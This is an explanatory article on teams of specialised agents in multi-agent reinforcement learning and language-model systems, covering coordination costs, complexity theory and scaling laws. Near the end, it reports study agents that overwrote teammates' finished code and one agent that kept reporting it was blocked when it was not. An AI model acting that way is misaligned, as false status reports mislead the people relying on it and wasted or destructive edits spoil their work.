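# Teams of specialised agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning: coordination overhead, communication costs and when teams beat single agents

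## What a team of specialised agents is and what it is compared with

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which several programs, called *agents*, learn to act in a shared environment. Each agent observes, chooses actions and pursues a goal. In the cooperative branch, the agents share a goal and a score. Two or more agents that share a goal but act on separate information form a *team*. A *specialist* handles one part of the team's task, while a *generalist* can carry out every part. From the early 1990s, the agents were mostly small learned controllers for games, simulations and robots. Since about 2023, many have been large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

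A team can do several things at once, but its members have to exchange information, wait for each other and resolve conflicts. An agent working alone has none of this overhead. Whether a team is worth using therefore depends on what the lone agent could have done, and researchers have used "the single agent" to mean at least three different things.

### Reinforcement learning in a kitchen

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. A popular test is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues turned into a research benchmark in 2019. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) gives rules in which a cook can move in four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of it. A soup needs three onions in a pot, some cooking time and a bowl, and the cooks have 400 time steps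 to deliver as many soups as they can.

Take a single cook first. The *state* is the full situation: where the cook stands, what it holds, what is in the pot. At each step the cook picks an *action*, the state changes, and the cook receives a *reward*, which is zero most of the time and positive when a soup goes out. A *policy* is the rule that turns situations into actions. The *return* is the sum of all rewards, usually with later ones counting for less:

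return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1. If a soup were worth 20 points and γ were 0.99, a soup delivered at step 50 would add about 12 points to the return and one delivered at step 100 about 7, so a policy that delivers soups sooner earns a higher return.

Nobody tells the cook that onions belong in pots. In Q-learning, the best-known method, the cook keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s, and corrects the estimate after every step:

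Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which adds the reward received to the best value available in the new state s′. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. Over many games, the value of delivering a soup spreads back to filling the bowl, then to filling the pot, then to fetching the first onion. Policy gradient methods, the other large family, adjust the policy directly in the direction that raises the return.

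*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) puts two cooks in a kitchen, each with a field of view too narrow to take in the whole room. The recipes change, and only some cooks can see the recipe displays. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), each cook sees only the 5 × 5 tiles around it. Some layouts hide the recipe until a cook presses a button, which deducts 5 points from the team's score and shows the recipe for ten steps.

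The standard model of such a situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or *Dec-POMDP*. Its parts, in the notation of Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look like this:

| Part | Meaning | In the kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | the set of n agents | two cooks |
| S | the possible states, with probabilities b₀ for the starting state | positions, contents of hands and pots, current recipe |
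| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i; one action per agent makes a *joint action* **a** | move, wait, interact |
| T(s, **a**, s′) | the probability that **a** turns state s into s′ | a third onion fills the pot; a delivery brings a random new recipe |
| R(s, **a**) | one reward for the whole team | points for a dish, minus 5 for the button |
| Oᵢ | what agent i may observe | the tiles near that cook |
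| O(**a**, s′, **o**) | the probability of the observations **o** once **a** has led to s′ | the recipe appears only to a cook within view of the display |
| H, γ | the number of steps (the horizon) and the discount factor | for example 400 steps |

Each agent has a *local policy*, which maps its own history of actions and observations to its next action. The local policies together form the *joint policy*, and solving the Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest expected return. An agent needs its history because, for example, a cook that reads the recipe and then walks to the onions must remember what it read. Amato warns that policies based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory.

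The problem is hard because it combines separate views with chance. If both cooks could see everything, each could work out the best joint plan and carry out its own half. They would fail only by picking plans that clash, such as both stepping aside into the same gap. The original Overcooked is like this, and Gessler and colleagues point out that its agents might therefore never need to communicate. Narrowing the cooks' views does not create that need by itself, because in a kitchen with no randomness they could follow a memorised sequence of moves without seeing anything. Once the recipe is random and only one cook can see it, the other needs to find out what it is. It may do so without any message. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses one layout in which the uninformed cook has to infer the dish from the ingredients its partner carries.

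### Agents built from language models

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *context window* is the most text it can take into account at once. The model becomes an agent when software lets it use *tools*, such as web search or a program that runs code. The model writes a request for a tool, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the result and writes its next request.

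Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe this loop in a way that closely matches the kitchen example. The agent's history is a list of tool calls and results, and its policy maps that history to the next tool call. Each step adds a call and its result to the list, and the software shortens the list when it outgrows the context window. So a language-model agent also acts on a local history, but its history is text and has a maximum length.

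The resemblance is limited because, as Amato observes, the best-known language-model teams do not learn or optimise a return; people write their rules of interaction by hand. The two traditions do sometimes overlap. Amato describes a version of Overcooked that Sun and colleagues built in 2025 for language-model agents, in which each agent can reach only part of the kitchen and only one knows the recipe. The agents answered requests for help more reliably than they made them.

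Most practical teams have a lead agent, the *orchestrator*, which splits the task and hands parts of it to *subagents*. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of code review, where one subagent looks for security holes, another checks the tests and a third checks the style. Each works in its own context window and sends back a short summary, which keeps the orchestrator's window free for the main task. The specialists can all be the same model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a "security reviewer" can be the same model as its lead with extra instructions and a restricted set of tools. In the older literature, by contrast, a specialist has usually learned a different policy from its partner's.

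Kim and colleagues count a system with a single decision-making loop as one agent. An agent that criticises and revises its own work within that loop is therefore not a team, even if its text reads as if several speakers wrote it.

### Five common arrangements

Kim and colleagues compare five arrangements, chosen so that each adds or removes one ingredient:

- **One agent** does everything in a single loop.
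- **Independent agents** work on the same task without contact, and a final step merges their outputs.
- **An orchestrator with workers** runs in rounds. The orchestrator hands out work, collects the results, checks them and decides whether another round is necessary. Workers talk only to the orchestrator.
- **Peers** all exchange messages with each other over several rounds of debate until they reach a consensus. Nobody is in charge.
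- **A hybrid** has an orchestrator but also lets workers contact each other directly.

In the table below, k is the maximum number of reasoning steps per agent (each step is one call to the model), n is the number of agents, r is the number of orchestrator rounds and d is the number of debate rounds. For the hybrid, p is the number of rounds of peer contact and m is the average number of peer requests per round. The first two columns follow Kim and colleagues, except for the hybrid's message count, which is added up from these definitions. The last column uses n = 3, k = 10, r = d = 2, p = 1 and m = 2, and treats each term as an exact count, although the formulas give only rates of growth.

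| Arrangement | Model calls | Messages | Small case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | k | 0 | 10 calls, 0 messages |
| Independent | nk + 1 | 1 | 31 calls, 1 message |
| Peers | dnk + 1 | dn | 61 calls, 6 messages |
| Orchestrator | rnk + r | rn | 62 calls, 6 messages |
| Hybrid | rnk + r + p | rn + pm | 63 calls, 8 messages |

The message column understates how much the peers communicate. It counts one message per agent per round, but every other agent also uses tokens to read that message. Over two rounds, three peers send 6 messages and make 12 readings, while ten peers send 20 messages and make 180 readings.

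If every agent has the same k, the orchestrated team makes six times as many calls as the single agent. To make the comparison fair, Kim and colleagues gave each team member fewer steps and the single agent more, so that the maximum totals matched.

Real systems do not always fit one row. Anthropic's coordination guide also describes agents that work through a shared store of findings without a lead, and notes that production systems often combine patterns. Claude Code's agent teams come close to the hybrid. A lead creates tasks on a shared list, teammates claim them, and any teammate can write to another's mailbox, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*.

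### Passing messages and dividing the work

*Communication* is passing messages between agents, and *coordination* is deciding which agent does what and when. Kim and colleagues separate the two in orchestrated teams, where splitting the task and monitoring progress is coordination and sending findings back and forth is communication. Among debating peers the two overlap, because agents use the same messages to share findings and direct the work.

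Coordination and communication can each occur without the other. Two cooks who have trained together may develop a habit where one fetches onions and the other handles bowls, so they coordinate without sending each other messages. Claude Code's task list similarly coordinates agents through built-in rules. A teammate cannot claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete, and a file lock stops two teammates from claiming the same one. Agents with a shared store, however, can read everything their teammates write and still investigate the same lead twice, as Anthropic warns.

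The costs need separate names for the same reason. *Communication cost* is the bandwidth, tokens, money or time used to send, read and act on messages. *Coordination overhead* is all the extra work a team does compared with one agent on the same task, including messages. Kim and colleagues measure overhead as (T_team − T_single) / T_single, where T counts reasoning turns, and their averages run from 58% for independent agents to 515% for the hybrid. These figures are compatible with matched budgets because only the maximum was matched, and a single agent that finishes early leaves the rest of its allowance unspent.

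### Three different single agents

A **central controller** is a single decision-maker that sees everything all the agents see and chooses all their actions. In the kitchen, it would see what both cooks see and control both of them. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, works this way, with one agent commanding every unit, whereas a well-known research benchmark based on the same game gives each unit its own agent. In principle no team can beat the best possible central controller, because the controller could always imitate the team. Amato adds a result from 2002 that if messages are instant, free and noiseless, the agents should share all their observations at every step, which turns the team into a central controller. Robots with a weak radio link cannot do this, so if they perform worse than a central controller, they are being compared with a system nobody could build for them.

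A team can be compared with **one general agent that has the same total budget**. This *equal-budget comparison* tests whether splitting the work helps once the extra computation is accounted for. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent a fixed allowance of "thinking" tokens, the text a model writes for itself before answering. Their main team divided the same allowance among a chain of workers. Thinking tokens exclude prompts and final answers, so this measure leaves out the team's repeated reading of the same material, which also adds to the bill.

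Some comparisons set the team against **one agent given a single attempt** in its ordinary configuration, with no limit on how many tokens the team uses. In a much-quoted 2025 comparison of this kind from Anthropic, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal research test. According to the same text, agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and teams about 15 times as many. These are averages over general use, not measurements from that test, but they suggest that the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. The single agent might have closed some of the gap with several attempts and *majority voting* (taking the most common answer). That setup would be hard to distinguish from the "independent agents" arrangement, which some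 researchers would call a team.

The single-attempt comparison cannot show that dividing the work caused the gain. It still has some value, because it reflects what a user sees when choosing between two products and because a lone agent cannot always use a larger budget. Tran and Kiela found that the visible reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 models levelled off well below the budget the researchers requested.

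In a made-up example, a team answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. A single agent answers 60 in one attempt and 72 when given the team's whole budget, while an ideal central controller would answer 80. Depending on which of these they used for comparison, three papers could truthfully report that the team wins, roughly ties or loses badly, and each could present its result as a finding about teams versus single agents.

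The meaning of "single agent" can shift within one argument. Tran and Kiela prove that a single agent with the full context can do at least as well as any team that works from messages about it, because that agent could write the same messages and apply the same rule to them. The theorem is about an ideal central controller, while their experiments test real models at equal budgets. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold when a model makes poor use of a long or noisy context. If a task fits comfortably in one context window, a general agent with the full budget comes close to the ideal, and the distinction hardly matters. If the material overflows the window, no available agent has the full context the theorem assumes, so I would not count the theorem as evidence against the team.

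## Why a team can do better than one agent at all

In theory, a team never beats an ideal central controller. The proof rests on a few strong assumptions, and a team has a real advantage only when one of them fails.

### The central controller can imitate any team

Take any team, with its local policies and its rules for sending messages, and give a central controller every agent's observations as they come in. At each step the controller can do the following:

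1. Work out which message each agent would have sent, since that depends only on what the agent has seen and received so far.
2. Work out what each agent would know after reading its messages.
3. Find the action that each local policy would then choose, and order it.

If a single controller copies the team's policies, the environment receives the same joint actions, so the same states and rewards follow with the same probabilities. If those policies involve chance, the controller can draw random numbers in the same way. It therefore earns at least the team's return, even without improving on the team's policies.

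Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, proved a version of this for teams that can send messages. They compared a team whose members report every observation with a team whose members do anything else, such as keep quiet or lie. The first team can always work out what the members of the second would have believed, and act as they would have. A team that reports everything is equivalent to a single agent that receives all the agents' observations and chooses all their actions.

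The argument needs four assumptions:

- Observations and orders travel instantly, without errors and at no cost.
- The controller can operate every body and tool that the team can.
- It remembers everything.
- It has unlimited computation, both to find the best policy and to run it in time.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* that a team of language-model agents with no limit on message length can also reproduce any single agent, because each member can pass its whole context to the next. So with unlimited resources the two perform equally well, and any difference between them comes from a limit on some resource.

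*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) splits a planner's risk of a wrong decision into two parts, V(H) + e(H), where H is the information the planner has. V(H) is the lowest risk anyone could achieve with that information, and e(H) is the extra risk from using it badly. In the paper's example, a service centre has twelve appointments but room for only eleven. Checking a proposed schedule against the capacity can reduce e. Reading a record that names an outside provider for the twelfth appointment can reduce V, which checking the schedule cannot do.

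### Information and bodies in different places

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. Neither can tell alone whether the right connector arrived, but they can by combining what they know. If there are two equally likely types of connector, each agent will correctly estimate a 50% chance of a match whatever it has seen. Exchanging these estimates therefore doesn't help, and the agents need to exchange the types they saw instead.

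In a test with more attributes, such as capacity and temperature, a model that received the underlying facts judged all 60 cases correctly, while combining the agents' probability estimates gave 44 correct answers. The estimates fail when facts have meaning only in combination. But when three agents each read a sensor with independent errors, Chu and Shen could recover the exact joint probability from the estimates alone.

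Scattered information is a reason to use a team only where gathering it in one place is slow, expensive or forbidden. Two connector types fit in a sentence, and one agent could read both. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reports that a small model with all the evidence answered 92.5% of questions correctly, compared with 18.2% for a debating team with the same evidence split among its members.

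A task that needs two bodies does not necessarily need two decision-makers. One cook cannot fetch onions and serve soup at the same moment, but a central controller could operate two cooks. A second decision-maker is needed when the link between the bodies is poor. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) mentions two robots pushing a box, which may lose pushing time when they communicate.

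Software agents can also face time limits. Several language-model agents can save time by reading different documents at once, though *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) notes that such teams share familiar problems with computer networks, including conflicting versions of the same data and waiting for the slowest member.

### Bounded memory and context

The guarantee that Tran and Kiela proved for a single agent with the full context relies on the *data processing inequality*, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about what the data describes. A message written from the full context therefore cannot contain more information about the answer than the context does. But a model that overlooks much of a long context is effectively working from a degraded copy. The inequality does not determine whether that copy is more informative than a good summary of the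 original, so the summary may be better.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, turn this into a calculation. Suppose a task is a chain of L steps, and define the loss of a step as the negative logarithm of its chance of success, so that losses can be added across steps. Each token of context raises the loss by λ. If one agent does the whole task, its context grows by k tokens with each step. If a new agent takes each step, it starts from a note of s tokens, and each handoff adds a loss h for whatever the note leaves out.

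At step t, the single agent carries k(t − 1) − s more tokens than a fresh agent would. Adding up the extra cost from step 2 to step L and setting it against L − 1 handoffs gives the condition for the fresh agents to win:

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

With illustrative values of 400 tokens per step, a 300-token note, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02, the right-hand side is 21.5. A single agent is therefore better for tasks of up to 21 steps, and a chain of fresh agents is better for longer ones. If λ is zero, so that a long context does no harm, the single agent is better at every length.

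They then tested the idea by having gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, keep a running balance through ledgers of deposits, fees and reversals of earlier transactions. The model ran at a low reasoning setting. The single agent worked through each ledger in one conversation. In the other arrangement, a fresh agent took over after every five transactions with a note from the previous agent.

| Transactions | Correct final balance, one conversation | Correct final balance, fresh agents |
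| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong when its context held fewer than 2,000 tokens, and about 71% when it held more than 36,000. Both arrangements had the same token allowance per step, but the notes used additional tokens. At 20 transactions the fresh agents generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent, so that comparison somewhat favours the fresh agents. At 100 transactions they generated nearly the same number.

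The damage from a long context depends on the task. When Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose before self-contained arithmetic problems, the same model did not make measurably more arithmetic mistakes, but it increasingly failed to give its answer in the requested format.

It is also debatable whether the ledger result is about teams. The advantage comes from fresh contexts, which a team provides but a single agent could also get by writing itself a note and clearing its context every five transactions. Anchan and Sen accept that this would be the same system, and they call the second agent "incidental" in a related case.

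A team's advantage may also shrink as models improve. Yu and colleagues ran 18 comparisons on five benchmarks with three models (GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen models of 7 and 27 billion parameters). Teams helped consistently when the messages kept nearly everything the next agent needed, and the weaker models gained most. When messages lost relevant details, the gains shrank or turned into losses, especially for stronger models, which could already pick out what mattered from a cluttered context.

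### Too many joint actions

The fourth assumption, unlimited computation, is the least realistic. If each of n agents has k possible actions, a central controller has to choose among kⁿ joint actions at every step. A cook in Overcooked has six actions, so two cooks have 36 joint actions, five have 7,776 and ten have 60,466,176. For each state of the kitchen, a controller that learned a separate value for every joint action of ten cooks would need over 60 million values, while ten cooks that each learned values for their own actions would need 60 in total.

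Splitting up the choice makes the search manageable, but the 60 values cannot represent how one cook's best move depends on what another is doing. The team can therefore fail to find the best joint plan. If a reward requires one particular move from all ten cooks at once, cooks trying actions at random will find it about once in 60 million steps.

It might seem that splitting the choice would also make the best plan easier to compute. In general the reverse is true. Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the size of the input. Four classes matter here:

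- **P**: a computer can solve the problem in a time that grows like a fixed power of the input size, such as n².
- **NP**: a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, though finding one may take much longer.
- **PSPACE**: the memory required grows like a fixed power of n, but the time may grow exponentially, like 2ⁿ.
- **NEXP**: even writing down and checking a proposed solution can take exponential time.

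A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. When a task has fewer steps than the environment has states, planning is P-complete for one agent that sees the full state and PSPACE-complete for one agent with partial observations. The standard model of a team with separate views is the Dec-POMDP. Bernstein and colleagues proved that, under the same limit on steps, it is NEXP-complete with as few as two agents. Since P and NEXP are known to differ, no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 10, 2 to the power 2ⁿ has 309 digits.

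The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a huge floor with a few types of tile, where rules limit which types may lie next to each other. The environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent must name a tile for its position. The team loses a point if the positions are the same but the tiles differ, or if the positions are adjacent and the tiles break the rules. Neither agent knows what the other saw, so to guarantee that they never lose a point, both must follow the same valid plan for the entire floor. A controller that saw both positions would only need to find two tiles that fit together there.

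The same difficulty appears even with two agents that each have two possible observations and two actions at each of three steps. Each agent has 14 possible observation histories and must assign an action to each, which gives 2²⁸, or about 268 million, joint policies. A central controller has far more possible policies, about 4 × 10⁵⁰, but it can choose the best action for one history at a time, working backwards from the last step. The two agents can't plan this way because the best action for one depends on what its partner would do in all the situations the first agent cannot tell apart.

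Pynadath and Tambe worked out how communication changes the picture:

| | Each agent sees the full state | Only the combined observations reveal the state | Even the combined observations leave it uncertain | Nobody observes anything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No messages | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Messages that may have a cost | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free messages | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

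Each entry is the complexity class for which the problem is complete. Free messages change the class only in the middle columns, where they make planning for a team as easy as planning for one agent. If messages can have a cost, the worst case is as hard as with no messages, partly because the agents must also plan when to send them.

These results concern finding the best policy in the worst case, and most practical teams settle for a good one. "Easy" is also relative to the size of the input, which includes a table of what every joint action does, so a polynomial-time method still has to deal with kⁿ entries. Even so, the results rule out one argument for teams, that dividing control makes optimal planning simpler.

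### Talking without new evidence

Many language-model teams consist of agents that have all read the same question and then discuss it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that such a discussion cannot add information. Let Y be the correct answer, S the evidence that all agents share, and X₁ to X_K whatever each agent has in addition. I(Y; X | S) stands for the information X gives about Y to someone who already knows S. The proposition says that if

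I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S) = 0,

then the full transcript T of any discussion satisfies I(Y; T | S) = 0. An ideal reader with the transcript and the shared evidence does no better than one with the shared evidence alone.

Each message depends only on the sender's evidence, earlier messages and random choices unrelated to Y, so the transcript is determined by S, X₁ to X_K and those random choices. Given S, X₁ to X_K contain no information about Y, so by the data processing inequality the transcript contains none either. Agents with identical evidence have no useful extra evidence, so they always meet this condition.

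The proposition is limited because it assumes an ideal reader. A hard arithmetic problem contains all the information needed to solve it, yet a model may fail on the first attempt and succeed after more work. In the terms of Ao and colleagues, discussion among agents with the same evidence does not change V but can still reduce e. The proposition therefore does not predict whether debate will beat other ways of using the same number of tokens. It also does not cover agents that can run code or look things up during the discussion, since those bring in new evidence.

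Some evidence is also useful only when all of it is combined. Suppose three agents each see a different one of three fair coin flips and must guess whether the total number of heads is odd. Two agents who pool their observations still have only a 50% chance of being right, because the answer depends on the third coin, but all three together can work out the answer. A designer who tested the agents only in pairs would wrongly conclude that none of them had anything to contribute.

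### Errors that cancel

One way to use extra computation on the same evidence is to let several agents answer independently and take a majority vote. If each is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a vote of three is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

More voters push the error towards zero. An ideal controller would gain nothing from this, since it has no avoidable errors to cancel.

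However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In a simple version of the model by Anchan and Sen, all voters give the same answer, right or wrong, with probability ρ, and otherwise they err independently. If each voter has an error rate of ε, the vote's error rate is at least ρε. With ρ at 0.3 in the example above, a vote of three is wrong 13.3% of the time, and adding voters can't bring that below 6%. Whether to vote or let one agent think for longer then depends on which method's error rate levels off lower as the budget grows.

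A team of different models may do better than repeated attempts by one model, because their mistakes may overlap less. This is not guaranteed. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined two small models from different developers, the errors overlapped less, but the vote improved by only 0.3 percentage points.

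## How much time parallel work can save

People often choose a team just to finish a job sooner. The time saved depends heavily on the task. Five agents can write five unrelated functions at the same time, but they can't test a program until it is written.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the basic limit in 1967, for machines with several processors. Suppose one agent needs an hour for a task. A fraction p of that hour, the *parallelisable fraction*, goes on work that several agents could do side by side. The rest, 1 − p, has to happen in sequence. If s agents split the parallel work equally, it takes p/s of an hour, while the sequential work takes as long as before. The *speedup*, which is the single agent's time divided by the team's, is therefore

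S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With five agents and p = 0.9, the team needs 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28 hours, so it is about 3.6 times faster than one agent. At p = 0.5 it is 1.7 times faster, and at p = 0.2 it is only 1.2 times faster. Adding agents doesn't shorten the sequential part, so the speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 10, 2 and 1.25 for these tasks. At p = 0.5, going from five agents to 100 raises the speedup only from 1.67 to 1.98.

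The formula overestimates the speedup because it leaves out everything agents do to coordinate. It can also underestimate the speedup because it holds the amount of work fixed, and people often use extra agents to do more in the same time, as John Gustafson pointed out in 1988. If five agents do five times as much parallel work and still finish in an hour, a single agent would need 0.1 + 5 × 0.9 = 4.6 hours for the same job. The speedup is then 4.6, and it keeps growing with the size of the team.

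### When an extra agent slows the team down

In Amdahl's formula another agent always helps, if only a little. Real computer systems often get slower beyond a certain size. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, accounts for this with the *universal scalability law*, which adds one term to Amdahl's. In the notation used above, it reads

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s + κ(s − 1))

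The new term is the time agents spend keeping their versions of the shared work consistent. Each agent must do this with s − 1 others, and each additional agent adds κ to the team's time, measured as a fraction of the time one agent would need for the whole task. In this formula, the team is fastest when s = √(p/κ), and a team of more than p/κ agents is slower than one agent working alone.

If κ is 0.02, each additional agent adds 72 seconds to the team's time on an hour-long task. The table shows the speedup without this penalty and then with it.

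| Agents | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.82 → 1.75 | 1.33 → 1.30 | 1.11 → 1.09 |
| 5 | 3.57 → 2.78 | 1.67 → 1.47 | 1.19 → 1.09 |
| 10 | 5.26 → 2.70 | 1.82 → 1.37 | 1.22 → 1.00 |
| 20 | 6.90 → 1.90 | 1.90 → 1.10 | 1.23 → 0.84 |

Seven agents work best for the mostly parallel task and three for the mostly sequential one, where the gain is only about 10%. Ten agents are no faster than one on the mostly sequential task.

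In *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008), Holtman and Gunther fitted the law to measurements of WebSphere, a program that runs business applications on a server. With their fitted values, 1 − p = 0.18 and κ = 0.00047, throughput peaks at about 42 simultaneous users and then falls. They write that such slowdowns in software are "not the exception but the norm". *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) applies the same law to groups of robots and notes that hardly anyone except Gunther has studied what happens beyond the peak.

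The law is less useful for predicting a new team's performance, because κ usually comes from fitting a curve to measurements of an existing system. It also assumes that every agent has to coordinate with every other agent. If workers communicate only with an orchestrator, most pairs of agents don't have to coordinate directly, although the workers may then have to queue for the orchestrator.

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and the design of their operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". If each part of a project needs separate coordination with every other part, the coordination effort grows as n(n − 1)/2. In Brooks's example, four workers need six times as much pairwise communication as two. Gunther compares the κ term directly to Brooks's law.

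Brooks also blamed the time newcomers need to learn a project, partly from colleagues who have to stop working to teach them. A language-model agent that joins halfway similarly starts with an empty context and has to read what the others have done. Each newcomer has to catch up only once, but the team has to coordinate for as long as it works. Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification".

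### Twenty functions and up to five agents

Elizabeth Mieczkowski and colleagues tested Amdahl's law on teams of language models in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, a preprint from March 2026 that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in November. Each team had one to five agents, all running the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). Each team had to write 20 small Python functions, each in its own file, with tests ready in advance. Together the functions made up a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data or a program for drawing vector graphics.

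Some functions formed a chain, each using the one before, and the rest were independent. In the mathematics library, the chain ran from adding two numbers through sums and means to the variance. The highly parallel version of each task had a chain of 2 functions (p = 0.9), the mixed version 10 (p = 0.5) and the highly serial version 16 (p = 0.2).

The teams worked in rounds. At the start of each round, every agent saw a list showing each function's status and owner. All the agents then replied at once, and software carried out the commands in their replies, such as claiming a function, editing a file or running the tests. Mieczkowski and colleagues ran each combination five times and measured the elapsed time.

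In their first experiment, a program assigned all the functions before the start and gave the whole chain to a single agent. As Amdahl's law predicts, teams gained most on highly parallel tasks, less on mixed ones and almost nothing on highly serial ones. But the average speedup on the highly parallel tasks was 2.19, significantly below Amdahl's limit, which rises from 1.8 for two agents to 3.6 for five. The GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams caused most of the shortfall. Considered separately, the Claude teams were not significantly below the limit.

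Amdahl's formula also sets too low a limit for these tasks. It assumes that the rest of the team is idle during the sequential part, but here one agent could work through the chain while the others wrote independent functions. If all functions took equally long, two agents could finish the mixed task in half the time by writing ten functions each, whereas the formula allows a speedup of only 1.33. Five agents could in principle finish the highly parallel task five times faster by writing four functions each. The teams therefore fell further short of the possible speedup than of Amdahl's limit. According to the published abstract, team scaling follows the classical laws. The order of the three task types fits that claim, but the experiment is weaker evidence for the exact curve.

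### Leaving the division of work to the agents

In their second experiment, the agents claimed functions for themselves. Most of the results got worse:

| Median | Assigned in advance | Claimed by the agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests along the way | 4 | 19 |
| Wait for the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |
| Growth in tokens minus speedup | 0.02 | 1.17 |

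A speedup of 0.88 means that the typical self-organised team took longer than one agent.

Many of the failures came from file conflicts. Agents edited the same file in the same round, replaced files that a teammate had finished, or tried to write a function before the one it depended on existed. The software had safeguards like those of Claude Code's task list, including a lock that let only one agent write to a file at a time. But such a lock does not stop an agent from waiting its turn and then overwriting good code.

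Agents that act at the same time can also make the same choice. In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the first function in the first round. The function was supposed to format a number, and one agent planned to round to two decimal places while another planned to round to three.

Self-organised teams sent more messages, and the number rose with team size. They also had more *idle rounds*, in which agents wrote messages but completed nothing. The preprint's appendix describes a mixed task in which 45% of a Gemini team's replies led to no progress. Several of these replies congratulated a teammate, and one promised to "stand by and cheer them on". The appendix also describes an agent in a Claude team of four that sent the same message for 13 rounds in a row, reporting that it was blocked on the fifth function although the code for functions 6 to 16 was ready.

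The agents' freedom to choose did help with *stragglers*, agents that take much longer than their teammates and keep them waiting. When nobody owns a function in advance, a fast agent can take on work that a slow one hasn't reached. With fixed assignments, the median wait was 3.91 seconds per round on mixed tasks and 1.73 on highly parallel ones. Part of the difference between the two kinds of task probably comes from uneven work, since the agent with the long chain has more to write. Letting agents choose saved about a second per round, far too little to make up for the conflicts and idle rounds. Large computing systems deal with stragglers by also giving a slow job to a second machine and using whichever result arrives first, which uses extra computation.

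Even when the work was divided well, teams could use many more tokens than a single agent. On the highly serial tasks, teams with fixed assignments used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent, for a speedup of 1.13. In self-organised teams, token use grew with the number of agents, but the speedup did not.

Teams are still expensive with newer models. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) reports that teams of GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as a single agent on a software-building benchmark. Team and single-agent scores differed significantly for only one of the four combinations of model and reasoning effort.

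The teams with fixed assignments, which Mieczkowski and colleagues call centralised, had no lead agent. A program divided the work using a list of dependencies that the researchers had written. An orchestrator would have had to discover the dependencies, write instructions and check the results, all of which takes time and tokens. The first column of the table therefore shows roughly how much a good plan helps, without counting the time and tokens needed to produce it.

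The results for self-organised teams probably look better than they should. The researchers excluded runs that reached the limit on rounds and repeated them up to twice. All the repeats were for self-organised teams, with 60 for GPT-5.2, 26 for Claude and 5 for Gemini. The clock also stopped when the agents reported that they had finished, without a final check that the tests passed.

Another reason for caution is that the functions were tiny. When a job takes a few seconds, a message about who should do it can take as long as the job. The same message would add very little to the total time of an hour-long job, so the penalty κ could be much smaller.

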